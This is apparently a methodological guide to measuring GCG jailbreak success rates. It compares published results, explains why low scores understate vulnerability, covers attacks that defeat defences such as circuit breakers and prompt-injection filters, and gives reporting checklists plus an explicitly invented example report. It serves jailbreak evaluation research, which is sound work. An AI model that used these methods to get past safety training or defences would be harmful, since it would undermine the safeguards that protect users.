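Researchers also use GCG on its own to test how well a model or defence withstands attack. The faults that weaken a GCG baseline in a comparison also weaken this test, so a low success rate alone isn't enough to tell whether the search was poor or the model or defence was robust.

### What a failed search rules out

A successful attack proves that a model has a weakness, because anyone can check the suffix and the reply. A failed search is much weaker evidence that the model has none, because a full GCG run tests only about 256,000 of the roughly 10⁹⁰ 20-token suffixes possible with Llama 2's vocabulary.

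Suppose that a working suffix exists for a share $v$ of the requests, and that the search finds one for a share $c$ of those. If the judge makes no mistakes,

$$\mathrm{ASR} = v \times c \le v$$

A success rate of 4% could mean that the model is vulnerable on 4% of requests and the search always finds a working suffix for them, or equally that the model is vulnerable on 80% of requests and the search finds one 5% of the time. The experiment measures only the product of these two rates. A correctly judged score is therefore a lower bound on the model's vulnerability to attack in general. It isn't an upper bound, even for GCG, because more steps or a corrected bug can raise $c$ without any change to the model.

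A GCG success rate is a lower bound on a model's vulnerability to attack, even with a confidence interval. If GCG fails on all of 100 requests, the 95% Wilson interval runs from 0% to 3.7%. That 3.7% is an upper limit only for the same search on more requests of the same kind, and a different search could succeed far more often.

A GCG success rate is a lower bound on a model's vulnerability only if the counted successes are real. A keyword judge that accepts rambling replies can raise the reported rate above the true one, and the reported rate is then not a reliable bound in either direction.

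### Stronger searches on the same models

Lin, He and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Understanding Jailbreak Attacks in LLMs*, ran GCG on all 520 AdvBench requests against five models. They then repeated the experiment with an objective that moves the model's internal representation of the prompt towards its representations of harmless prompts, instead of making the target string more likely. They also ran Liu and colleagues' AutoDAN, which uses a genetic algorithm.

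| Model | GCG | GCG, new objective | AutoDAN |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna-7B | 99.6% | 98.8% | 99.4% |
| Gemma-7B | 62.3% | 80.8% | 59.8% |
| Llama-3-8B | 57.1% | 73.8% | 1.9% |
| Llama-2-7B-Chat | 41.0% | 69.4% | 13.1% |
| Llama-2-13B-Chat | 26.2% | 62.3% | 5.2% |

On Llama-2-7B, the count rose from 213 requests to 361, so the new objective succeeded on at least 148 requests where plain GCG had failed. Some of these may be judge errors, because each search stopped as soon as HarmBench's judge accepted a reply, and the same judge produced the final score, but both versions of GCG had that advantage.

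Jia, Pang and colleagues (2025), in *Improved Techniques for Optimization-Based Jailbreaking on Large Language Models*, raised the success rate on Llama-2-7B further with I-GCG, a variant that makes three changes to GCG. They tested each change alone. They used 50 AdvBench requests chosen to avoid duplicates, and counted a reply as a success only if it passed a keyword test, a check by GPT-3.5 and manual review.

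| Version | ASR | Average steps | Total hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain GCG | 54% | 510 | 38.3 |
| Different target string | 82% | 955 | 71.6 |
| Several tokens replaced per step | 72% | 418 | 31.9 |
| Search starts from a suffix made for another request | 68% | 180 | 13.5 |
| All three changes | 100% | 55 | 4.2 |

(For the version that replaces several tokens, the paper gives both 31.9 and 38.3 hours. Only 31.9 fits the number of steps.)

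Plain GCG succeeded on 27 of the 50 requests (54%), and I-GCG with all three of its changes succeeded on all 50. Without the added wording in the target, but with the other two changes, I-GCG still succeeded on 92%, so at least 19 of plain GCG's 23 failures came from the search and not from the choice of target. People checked the replies, so the 100% is a solid lower bound on the model's vulnerability to these requests. Treating the 54% as a measure of the model's resistance would have been wrong for nearly half of them.

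Even a perfect search for the target string wouldn't show the highest success rate an attack could reach. Geisler, Wollschläger and colleagues (2025), in *REINFORCE Adversarial Attacks on Large Language Models*, call the usual objective inconsistent because improving it doesn't always strengthen the attack. In their example, GCG found a suffix that gave the target a probability of over 60% on Gemma 1.1 7B, but the model then finished the reply harmlessly. They replaced the fixed target with an objective that samples the model's own replies and favours those that a judge scores as harmful. This roughly doubled GCG's success rate on HarmBench's requests for Llama-2-7B and Llama-3-8B. They warn that a low success rate under the usual objective may lead researchers to overestimate robustness "grossly".

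### Low scores on newer models

In Dotsinski and Eustratiadis's tests on Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-7B, GCG succeeded only slightly more often than the plain request. Their alternative attack writes an agreeing opening into the model's reply. Counting a request as a success if any of three wordings of that opening worked, the attack succeeded on 90% of the same 100 requests on Llama and 22% on Gemma. Generating and judging all the replies for three models took about 7 hours of A100 time, while the GCG searches took about 64 hours.

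This method requires control over the start of the reply, which people who run an open model themselves have but users of a company's chat page usually don't. The 90% is therefore a minimum success rate for attackers with this access, not for someone who can only add a suffix. Still, it shows that Llama could answer most of these requests and that the judge could recognise an answer, so GCG's low score must have another cause.

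Dotsinski and Eustratiadis offer three explanations for the low scores: their early-stopping rule, the natural spread of GCG's results, and better training of newer models against well-known attacks.

Better training can't explain the Gemma result if the other teams tested the same version of the model, because Lin and colleagues got 62% on Gemma-7B with plain GCG, and Wang and colleagues got 63% with GPT-4 as the judge. Better training is a more plausible explanation for the Llama-3.1-8B result. Beyer and colleagues' much higher rates on that model count against it, but they used HarmBench's requests. Like Lin and colleagues, they also in effect counted a success at any step, which can raise a rate a great deal. Wang and colleagues got 42% after 500 steps on the closely related Llama-3-8B.

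GCG can do better on a newer model than on an older one. In Lin and colleagues' experiment, its success rate was 16 points higher on Llama-3-8B than on the older Llama-2-7B, while AutoDAN's was 11 points lower. Meta may have trained Llama 3 to refuse the well-known jailbreak prompts that AutoDAN starts from.

Random variation between runs could explain a low universal rate, but not the low individual rates. Each individual rate is based on 100 separate searches, so chance moves it by only a few percentage points.

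Their version of GCG is therefore the most likely cause, certainly for Gemma and probably for much of the Llama result. Running the original code on the same 100 requests would show how much of the low score is due to the reimplementation.

### Scores that fall with model size

*The Resurgence of GCG Adversarial Attacks on Large Language Models* reports GCG's success rate on AdvBench for three models of very different sizes, with GPT-4o as the judge and ten seeds per request.

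| Model | Parameters | ASR | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 0.5 billion | 62.6% | 3.5 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 1 billion | 39.9% | 3.2 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 20 billion | 4.0% | 2.0 |

The paper concludes that larger models are more robust to direct GCG attacks, probably because their loss is a more complicated function of the input, which makes good suffixes harder to find. This would explain why the search fails, but it gives no reason to think that large models have fewer working suffixes.

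The search also tested only 20,000 candidates (100 per step for 200 steps), less than a tenth of the original number. If larger models need longer searches, a small fixed number of candidates will produce lower success rates on larger models even when all the models are equally vulnerable.

The three models come from three developers and differ in training as well as size. GPT-OSS-20B also writes out its reasoning before it answers, so an agreeing opening may be less likely to lead it to comply. The same search succeeded against GPT-OSS-20B 12.3% of the time on a set of harmful programming requests, three times as often as on AdvBench.

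Comparisons within one model family are better evidence about size, and they show smaller effects. With GPT-4 as the judge, Wang and colleagues got 48% on the 7-billion-parameter Llama-2 and 47% on the 13-billion one. Lin and colleagues found that the success rate was 15 points lower on the larger model with plain GCG, but only 7 points lower with the new objective, which improved the search. A direct test on GPT-OSS-20B would be to run the search for several times as many steps and see whether the success rate keeps rising.

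### Defences that cite a low GCG score

A low GCG score is even weaker evidence that a defence works, because a defence can disrupt GCG's search without affecting other attacks. Geisler and colleagues tested Llama 3 with circuit breakers, a defence that retrains a model to resist attacks. GCG succeeded on about 2% of HarmBench requests with the usual objective and 50% with their own objective. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) later reached 100% against circuit breakers on HarmBench, using a language model trained by trial and error to write attacks.

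Nasr and colleagues tested twelve defences, including circuit breakers. Most of the papers that introduced these defences had reported attack success rates near zero. Nasr and colleagues chose an attack method for each defence, adapted it using a large computing budget, and reached success rates above 90% against most of them. They checked the successful attacks by hand to make sure that they hadn't been scored as successes by mistake.

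"The Attacker Moves Second" criticises two common ways of testing a defence: reusing a fixed list of old attack prompts, and running a general-purpose attack such as GCG with little compute and without adapting it to the defence. In both cases the defender has already seen the attack, whereas a real attacker gets to see the defence first. The paper also considers current gradient-based attacks unreliable and recommends methods that work directly on text, so even a carefully run GCG attack is one of the weaker tests of a defence.

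Nasr and colleagues found that no automated test was enough by itself. On a subset of the defences, their automated search succeeded in 69% of cases, while people in a competition with over 500 participants collectively succeeded in all of them. They write that an experiment can never prove a defence robust and can only "fail to prove that the defense is broken".

The twelve defences weren't a random sample, and the tests differed from one defence to another, so the results don't give a failure rate for defences in general. They are also little evidence of how much computation an attack needs, since Nasr and colleagues deliberately set no tight limit on it.

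Starting GCG's search from a better suffix can be enough to defeat a defence, without any change to the algorithm. In *Auditing Prompt Injection Defenses Before They Reach Users*, Yang, Stevanoski and colleagues (2025) studied defences against prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in a document that a model processes for someone else. Two of these defences had reported GCG success rates near zero. Yang and colleagues started the search from suffixes they had found using a developer's privileged access to the training process, and the success rate rose to as much as 100% on one defence and 96% on the other. The judge can't explain the increase, because in the main test an attack succeeded if the reply began with one fixed word.

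Ordinary attackers don't have that access, so these rates don't predict how often they would succeed. But the working suffixes did exist, and the earlier searches missed them. Yang and colleagues also found that attackers without the privileged access could exploit the same weaknesses.

### Suffixes carried over from other models

When researchers can't run GCG on a model directly, they often test it with suffixes optimised on other models. A low score is then even weaker evidence about the model, since the search never used that model.

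Meade, Patel and Reddy tested how reliably suffixes transfer between 13 open models in *Investigating Adversarial Trigger Transfer in Large Language Models*. They optimised three suffixes on each of several groups of models, using 25 varied AdvBench requests. They measured how much each suffix raised the success rate above the plain request's, with another model, Llama-Guard, as the judge. Suffixes from Vicuna and Guanaco transferred to some models but not others. The average increase was close to zero on six models trained with preference optimisation, which uses judgments of which replies are better. Suffixes didn't even transfer reliably between the 7B and 13B versions of Llama-2.

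These results don't contradict those of Zou and colleagues on the models both teams tested. When Meade and colleagues copied the original setup (500 steps, keyword scoring and the best of three suffixes), they got similar transfer rates on Guanaco-7B, MPT-7B and two Vicuna models. They attribute their different conclusion to the wider range of models they tested.

Jia and colleagues report that GCG suffixes from Vicuna and Guanaco succeeded 54% of the time on Starling-7B, one of the six models on which Meade and colleagues found almost no effect. Part of the difference may be that Jia and colleagues didn't subtract the success rate of the same requests without a suffix.

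Lin and colleagues' results show that a low transfer score can be misleading. They took the suffixes from their first 100 GCG searches on Llama-2-7B and tried them on other models. About 40 of those suffixes had worked on Llama-2-7B itself.

| Model | Suffixes from Llama-2-7B | GCG run on the model itself |
|---|---|---|
| Vicuna-7B | 8% | 99.6% |
| Gemma-7B | 3% | 62.3% |
| Llama-3-8B | 2% | 57.1% |

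Someone who had only the transfer scores would think Vicuna fairly safe, although a direct search broke it almost every time.

Meade and colleagues also ran GCG directly on the six preference-optimised models, and here they read low scores as robustness. On Llama-2-13B, three universal suffixes raised the success rate by an average of 4 points. Two of them produced no harmful replies after up to 24 hours of searching, so the third must have worked on about 3 of the 25 requests. Meade and colleagues acknowledge that some searches didn't converge, but argue that they used more computation than an average attacker could. Their result is good evidence that universal GCG suffixes for this model are hard to find, but not that the model resists suffixes in general. Lin and colleagues got it to give harmful replies to 26% of requests by running a separate GCG search for each one, and to 62% with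 the new objective.

### What a fixed, weak attack can still measure

Low GCG scores can still be useful for comparing models. Even a weak attack can detect a difference between two models, provided that the same attack is used on both and suits them equally well. In Lin and colleagues' experiment, plain GCG understated the vulnerability of four of the five models, but it ranked all five in the same order as the stronger version did. It was therefore enough to identify which model was easiest to attack with a suffix.

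The ranking doesn't hold for every kind of attack. Llama-3-8B ranked last under AutoDAN, below both Llama-2 models, but above them under both versions of GCG.

Models can also differ in how many steps GCG needs to succeed. Meade and colleagues found that after 100 steps, GCG had raised the success rate by at least 40 points on most models whose developers had only trained them to imitate good replies. It had not raised the rate at all on Llama-2-7B or on a version of Starling-7B, so those two models evidently take more steps to attack. Their training method may not be the whole reason, because GCG succeeded as quickly on a small model that Meade and colleagues trained themselves with preference optimisation as it did on the others.

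Making an attack take more computing time matters in practice if many attackers use public code and give up when it fails. Nasr and colleagues accept that detection filters are useful for blocking unsophisticated attempts, even though adapted attacks get past them. But they don't accept a few days of GPU time as real security, and the time an attack takes can fall quickly. Jia and colleagues' changes cut the time to attack 50 requests on Llama-2 from 38.3 hours to 4.2, plus up to about an hour and a half to make the starting suffix. The time measured with plain GCG is what an attacker would need without a better method.

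For the same reasons, a developer can run one fixed version of GCG on each new release of a model. If the success rate falls from 50% to 10% with the same requests, settings and judge, something about the model has changed. The new release may resist harmful requests better, or it may just be less likely to open any reply with "Sure, here is". Developers can also train against the test itself. Geisler and colleagues expect them to eliminate the agreeing replies that GCG aims for first, because so many researchers test for those. GCG's success rate would then fall from release to release even if other harmful replies remained just as easy to obtain.

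## Reporting a GCG baseline that others can compare

Nobody can now explain many of the gaps between published GCG rates, because the papers left out details such as the stopping rule, the exact prompt or the first token of the target. Chouldechova and colleagues reviewed the jailbreak literature and found that papers often define their success rates ambiguously and leave the calculation out of the released code. They add that a flawed comparison often can't be repaired afterwards unless the team logged its runs in great detail. A team should therefore make most of the decisions below, and start saving records, before its first search.

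### Decide what the rate is for

A GCG success rate can serve as a baseline for a new attack or as evidence about a model or defence, and the two uses need different experiments.

| | Baseline for a new attack | Evidence about a model or defence |
|---|---|---|
| Quantity to estimate | the difference between two attacks with equal resources | how vulnerable the model is, at the least |
| Search | same budget and same amount of tuning as the new attack | the strongest search the team can afford, adapted to the defence |
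| Suffix to score | chosen by the same rule for both attacks | any suffix that works, with people checking the replies |
| Response to a low rate | check the baseline for faults | search harder |

Chouldechova and colleagues recommend stating the question as a threat model that specifies what counts as success, which requests the claim covers, and what knowledge and resources the attacker has. For a GCG baseline, the statement might read "the chance that one reply to one suffix, found in 500 steps with full access to the weights, makes a reasonable attempt at a request like those in AdvBench". To write this, the team has to choose the number of attempts and the criterion for success.

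### Fix the requests, model, prompt and judge

Changing the judge alone can move GCG's success rate by 20 percentage points or more, so a team that picks its judge or requests after seeing results can unintentionally favour its own attack.

Nguyen and colleagues list the minimum another team would need to repeat an evaluation. The list includes the identity of every request, the versions of the model and tokenizer, the number format, the system prompt, the seeds, and every prompt and reply in order, with failed calls and retries. A team running GCG should also save the exact tokens the model received and the suffix from every step, so that it can later work out what the score would have been under a different stopping rule.

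The plan should also say how to count replies that the judge refuses to grade. In Alotaibi and Ahmed's experiments, the judge refused to grade 240 of 8,003 replies, and a second model graded 167 of those as successful attacks. Counting the judge's refusals as failed attacks would have lowered the success rates by 7 to 9 percentage points for most of the defences. The judge also changed its verdict on 4.7% of repeated calls with identical input, even at temperature 0, so Alotaibi and Ahmed had it grade each reply five times and used the majority verdict.

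### Run a case with a known answer

Before trusting a low rate on a new model, a team should run its program on a model where others have measured GCG. Vicuna-7B is the usual choice because several papers report individual rates near 99%. Twenty requests are enough to catch a badly broken program, since a program with a true success rate of 97% would fail on three or more of them only about 2% of the time. With an early exit, Hu and colleagues' searches on Vicuna averaged 3 minutes, so this check takes about an hour on an A100.

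A pass is weak evidence, though, as the individual rates from papers that tested both Vicuna and Llama-2 show.

| Source | Judge | Vicuna-7B | Llama-2-7B-Chat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zou and colleagues | reasonable attempt | 99% | 56% |
| Guo and colleagues | keywords | 100% | 90% |
| Liu and colleagues | keywords | 97.1% | 45.4% |
| Wang and colleagues | keywords | 100% | 51% |
| Hu and colleagues | HarmBench's judge | 99.4% | 53.8% |
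| Lin and colleagues | HarmBench's judge | 99.6% | 41.0% |
| Nguyen and colleagues | keywords | 90% | 34% |
| Li, Fung and colleagues | keywords | 81.3% | 55.4% |

The first six teams' success rates differ by at most 3 points on Vicuna but by up to 49 points on Llama-2. Li, Fung and colleagues sampled replies at random and used an unusually broad list of refusal words. They would probably have failed the check, even though their Llama-2 rate is higher than most. The check should therefore use the same reply settings and judge as the paper it is compared with. Twenty requests are also too few to reliably detect a moderately weak search. A search with a true success rate of 85% on Vicuna would still succeed on 18 or more of the 20 requests in about 40% of checks.

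A second check on Llama-2 is more informative. On that model, Beyer and colleagues measured a GCG success rate of 91% with the blank token at the start of the target and 63% without it, counting a request as a success if the attack worked at any of 250 steps. The check is to run GCG on 30 of the same HarmBench requests and see whether at least 24 succeed. A program as good as their correct version would pass about 98% of the time, and one that omits the token about 4%. The 30 searches would take roughly five hours, plus the time to generate and judge replies along the way.

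### Use the loss to diagnose failures

If the program passes both checks and still scores low on a new model, the team should look at the failed searches one by one.

| Loss at the end | Model's reply | Likely cause | What to try |
|---|---|---|---|
| still falling | refusal | too few steps | a longer search |
| high and flat | refusal | a stuck search, a target with the wrong tokens, or a defence that disrupts the search | another seed or starting string; compare the target with a natural reply, token by token |
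| low | refusal from the first word | an improbable first token, or a suffix that changed when converted to text | check the first token's probability and the tokens the model received |
| low | the target, then a refusal | the model backs out after agreeing | a different target or objective |

"High" and "low" here are relative to other searches on the same model. Only the last row is direct evidence that the model resists the attack, and only for this target.

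A falling loss doesn't guarantee that a longer search will work. *Snare* (2026) tested GCG, adapted to the defence, against a model protected by TrapSuffix. The average loss kept falling slowly as the search grew from 1,000 steps to 4,000, but the success rate stayed at 0%. The paper concludes that more steps are not enough to get past the defence. The result is good evidence about that search, but a different objective or starting point might still succeed.

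### Repeat the search

In the individual setting, rerunning part of the request set with a second seed is usually enough to show whether the program breaks roughly the same requests each time. Chance matters far more in the universal setting, so the team has to repeat the whole search and report the rate for every suffix.

It is worth checking that the repeats are independent. In an earlier version of their work, Alotaibi and Ahmed let searches against different defences use the same stream of random numbers. When a defence didn't interfere with the search, the program replayed the same search, so the defences seemed to fail together more often than they actually did. In the corrected version, at most 2% of the final prompts were identical between any two runs.

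Generating the replies needs less repetition. *Refusing Everything Looks Safe* (2026) reran models on encoded prompts, always taking the most probable token, and found that 1.0% to 4.3% of refusal verdicts changed. The changes nearly cancelled out, so the refusal rates hardly moved. But if two judges score separately generated replies, some of their disagreement will come from differences between the replies, so every judge should score the same saved text.

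### Report more than the rate

Papers should report the **unattacked rate**, the success rate on the plain requests without the suffix, so that readers can tell how much the suffix added. Nguyen and colleagues' model judge counted 34% of Vicuna-7B's replies to GCG prompts as successes, but it also counted 24% of the replies to the plain requests. The difference is five requests in 50, which could be chance. Papers should sample as many replies to each plain request as to each attacked one.

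A high compliance rate without an attack can also mean that the requests are not very harmful. Chouldechova and colleagues examined a dataset where Llama-2 had complied with 31% of the plain requests. In the political activities category, they judged that complying would clearly break OpenAI's policy for only one request in ten.

A GCG baseline should include success rates from both a keyword judge and a model judge. The keyword rate lets readers compare the result with older papers, while the model-judged rate is closer to what most readers want to know. People should also read a sample of replies to each attack.

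**An interval.** The Wilson interval is enough for an individual rate. For universal suffixes, the interval has to reflect the spread between suffixes.

*AdversariaLLM* measures computation by the number of model runs, the elapsed time and the number of arithmetic operations, and it records the computation used to find a suffix separately from that used to generate replies. GPU-hours alone are ambiguous because GPUs differ in speed. Dotsinski and Eustratiadis ran some searches on the newer H100 and counted each H100 hour as 1.5 to 1.8 A100 hours, depending on the model. They did not count failed runs or development work, which is reasonable because they disclosed it.

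### What standard benchmarks have achieved

HarmBench and JailbreakBench, both from 2024, each fixed a set of requests and a judge, so attacks tested on the same benchmark are much easier to compare. Rates from one benchmark still can't be compared with rates from the other. HarmBench reported 32.5% for individual GCG on Llama-2-7B-Chat, whereas the JailbreakBench results in *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* are 2% to 6% on Llama-2 and 78% to 83% on Vicuna. According to *AdversariaLLM*, few researchers have adopted such frameworks, and new papers often come with their own code. Its companion package, JudgeZoo, covers only the judging. It contains 13 judges from earlier papers and warns users when their settings differ from the originals.

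A newer approach is to reproduce each attack from its paper. In *Jailbreak Foundry*, Fang, Zheng and colleagues (2026) used AI agents to turn papers on 30 attacks into working code, then ran each attack with its paper's own requests, target model and, where possible, judge. The reproduced rates averaged 0.26 points higher than the published ones, but individual results ranged from 16 points below the published rate to 20 points above it. The typical gap was about 6 points, and six attacks differed by more than 10.

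The average gap is tiny partly because the system tried to repair only attacks that scored more than 10 points too low. It kept a repaired version only if it scored at least as well as the original. The repairs raised six attacks by an average of about 9 points, so without them the average gap would have been about −1.5 points. That is still small, but the gaps for single attacks matter more to anyone reproducing one baseline.

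Fang and colleagues also measured how much the original code helps. For five attacks, the average success rate was 66.5% when the agents had only the paper and 86.3% when they also had the code. The published average was 77.0%, so the agents were 10.5 points below it without the code and 9.3 points above it with the code. Fang and colleagues attribute most of the code's benefit to low-level choices that the papers didn't spell out.

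GCG was not among the 30 attacks because the system does not have access to gradients yet. Nobody has published a comparable reproduction gap for GCG, but it is probably no smaller, since GCG depends on exact tokens while the 30 attacks mostly rewrite the request in ordinary text. As a rough guide, a team whose result is within 6 points of a published GCG rate has no reason to suspect a fault, but one that is 20 points away should look for the cause.

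### Report a range of configurations

Maple, Kumar and Tapwal (2026), in *Single-Configuration Attack Success Rate Is Not Enough*, argue that papers should publish the success rate of every configuration they tried. They propose two summary measures. *Union coverage* is the share of requests that at least one configuration breaks. The *variant sensitivity measure* (VSM) is the gap between the best and the average configuration, as a share of the best:

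$$\mathrm{VSM} = \frac{\text{best ASR} - \text{mean ASR}}{\text{best ASR}}$$

A VSM of 0 means that every configuration did equally well, and a value near 1 means that only a few worked. The tests covered two attacks, PAIR and bijection learning, on 100 HarmBench requests. In PAIR, one language model keeps rewriting the request in response to the target's replies. In bijection learning, the attacker teaches the target a letter code through examples and then sends the request in that code.

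| Attack and model | Configurations | Best | Mean | VSM | Union coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PAIR, Mistral-7B | 9 | 69% | 39.7% | 0.43 | 88% |
| PAIR, Qwen3-0.6B | 9 | 75% | 51.6% | 0.31 | 93% |
| Bijection, Mistral-7B | 36 | 81% | 15.9% | 0.80 | 100% |
| Bijection, Qwen3-0.6B | 36 | 52% | 7.1% | 0.86 | 85% |
| Bijection, Llama-3.1-8B | 36 | 17% | 2.7% | 0.84 | 43% |

The case for publishing every rate is strong, but both summary measures need careful reading. VSM depends on which configurations a team includes. The best bijection setting on Mistral left all 26 letters unchanged, so the request wasn't encoded. Among the six configurations with that setting, the mean is 65.7% and VSM falls from 0.80 to 0.19. Union coverage is a form of ASR@k with one attempt per configuration, so it rises with the number of configurations and accumulates the judge's false successes. Maple and colleagues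 report no control that runs one configuration 36 times, so it isn't clear how much of the gain comes from variety rather than extra attempts.

They didn't test GCG, but Li and colleagues' ten universal runs on Llama-2-7B give a VSM of 0.52, even though those runs differed only in their random draws.

### What the extra runs cost

In reply to the objection that GCG is too slow for all this, Maple and colleagues say they are asking for fuller reporting of configurations that teams already run, not for every possible combination. If a team saved every step of its GCG runs, it can calculate success rates at different step limits, or under different rules for keeping a suffix, without new searches. It does need new searches to test other seeds, targets or suffix lengths.

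Dotsinski and Eustratiadis's individual GCG baseline took about 64 A100-hours for 300 searches, with 100 requests each on Gemma-7B (18 hours), Llama-3.1-8B (24 hours) and Qwen3-8B (22 hours). At the Llama speed, the whole procedure for one model would take roughly as long as their full baseline.

| Part | Searches | A100-hours |
|---|---|---|
| Check on Vicuna-7B | 20, with an early exit | 1 |
| Check on Llama-2-7B-Chat | 30, of 250 steps each | 5 |
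| Main run | 100 | 24 |
| Second seed | 50 | 12 |
| Replies and judging | none | 2 |
| Total | 200 | 44 |

Their searches used a patience rule. At HarmBench's 20 minutes per search, the total would be closer to 58 hours. Either way, the total is a small part of the roughly 450 hours their main results took. The checks on known cases take only six hours and don't need to be repeated for each new model.

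For much larger models, running 100 searches may be impractical. Testing fewer requests and accepting a wide interval is then better than dropping the checks, because readers can see from the interval how uncertain the result is, but they can't allow for a fault that nobody detected.

### An example report

The following run is invented. It uses GCG as a baseline on Llama-2-7B-Chat, at 20 minutes per search.

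| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Question | How often does plain GCG succeed with one suffix and one reply per request? |
| Requests | 100 AdvBench behaviors, drawn at random before the run; list released |
| Model and prompt | Llama-2-7B-Chat, 16-bit, Meta's template, no system prompt; full token sequences released |
| Search | individual; 20 tokens, *k* = 256, *B* = 512; AdvBench targets with the blank first token |
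| Stopping and selection | 500 steps, no early exit; lowest-loss suffix |
| Replies | one per request, temperature 0, 512 tokens |
| Known cases | Vicuna-7B: 20 of 20 by keywords; Llama-2 on HarmBench requests, success at any of 250 steps: 27 of 30 |
| Success, HarmBench's judge | 47 of 100 (95% interval 38–57%) |
| Success, keywords | 58 of 100 (48–67%) |
| Plain requests | 0 of 100 by HarmBench's judge (0–4%); 1 of 100 by keywords |
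| Human check | people confirmed 23 of 25 judged successes and 22 of 25 judged failures |
| Failed searches | 38 ended with a high loss and a refusal; 15 produced the target and then a refusal |
| Second seed, 50 requests | 22 successes, against 24 with the first seed; 17 in common (φ = 0.52) |
| Computation | 50 A100-hours for the searches, 6 for the checks, 2 for replies and judging |

The human check allows a rough correction of the judge's count. If 92% of the 47 judged successes are real, and 12% of the 53 judged failures are successes that the judge missed, the true count is about 43.2 + 6.4, or 49.6 out of 100. This is close to the original 47 because the judge's two kinds of error nearly cancel. A better search could raise the rate by an unknown amount, since 38 searches ended with a high loss.

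The paper could state the result like this: "We ran GCG for 500 steps on each of 100 randomly chosen AdvBench requests, with one suffix per request. The attack succeeded against Llama-2-7B-Chat on 47% of the requests (95% interval 38–57%) according to HarmBench's judge, compared with 0% for the same requests without a suffix. A stronger search might succeed more often."
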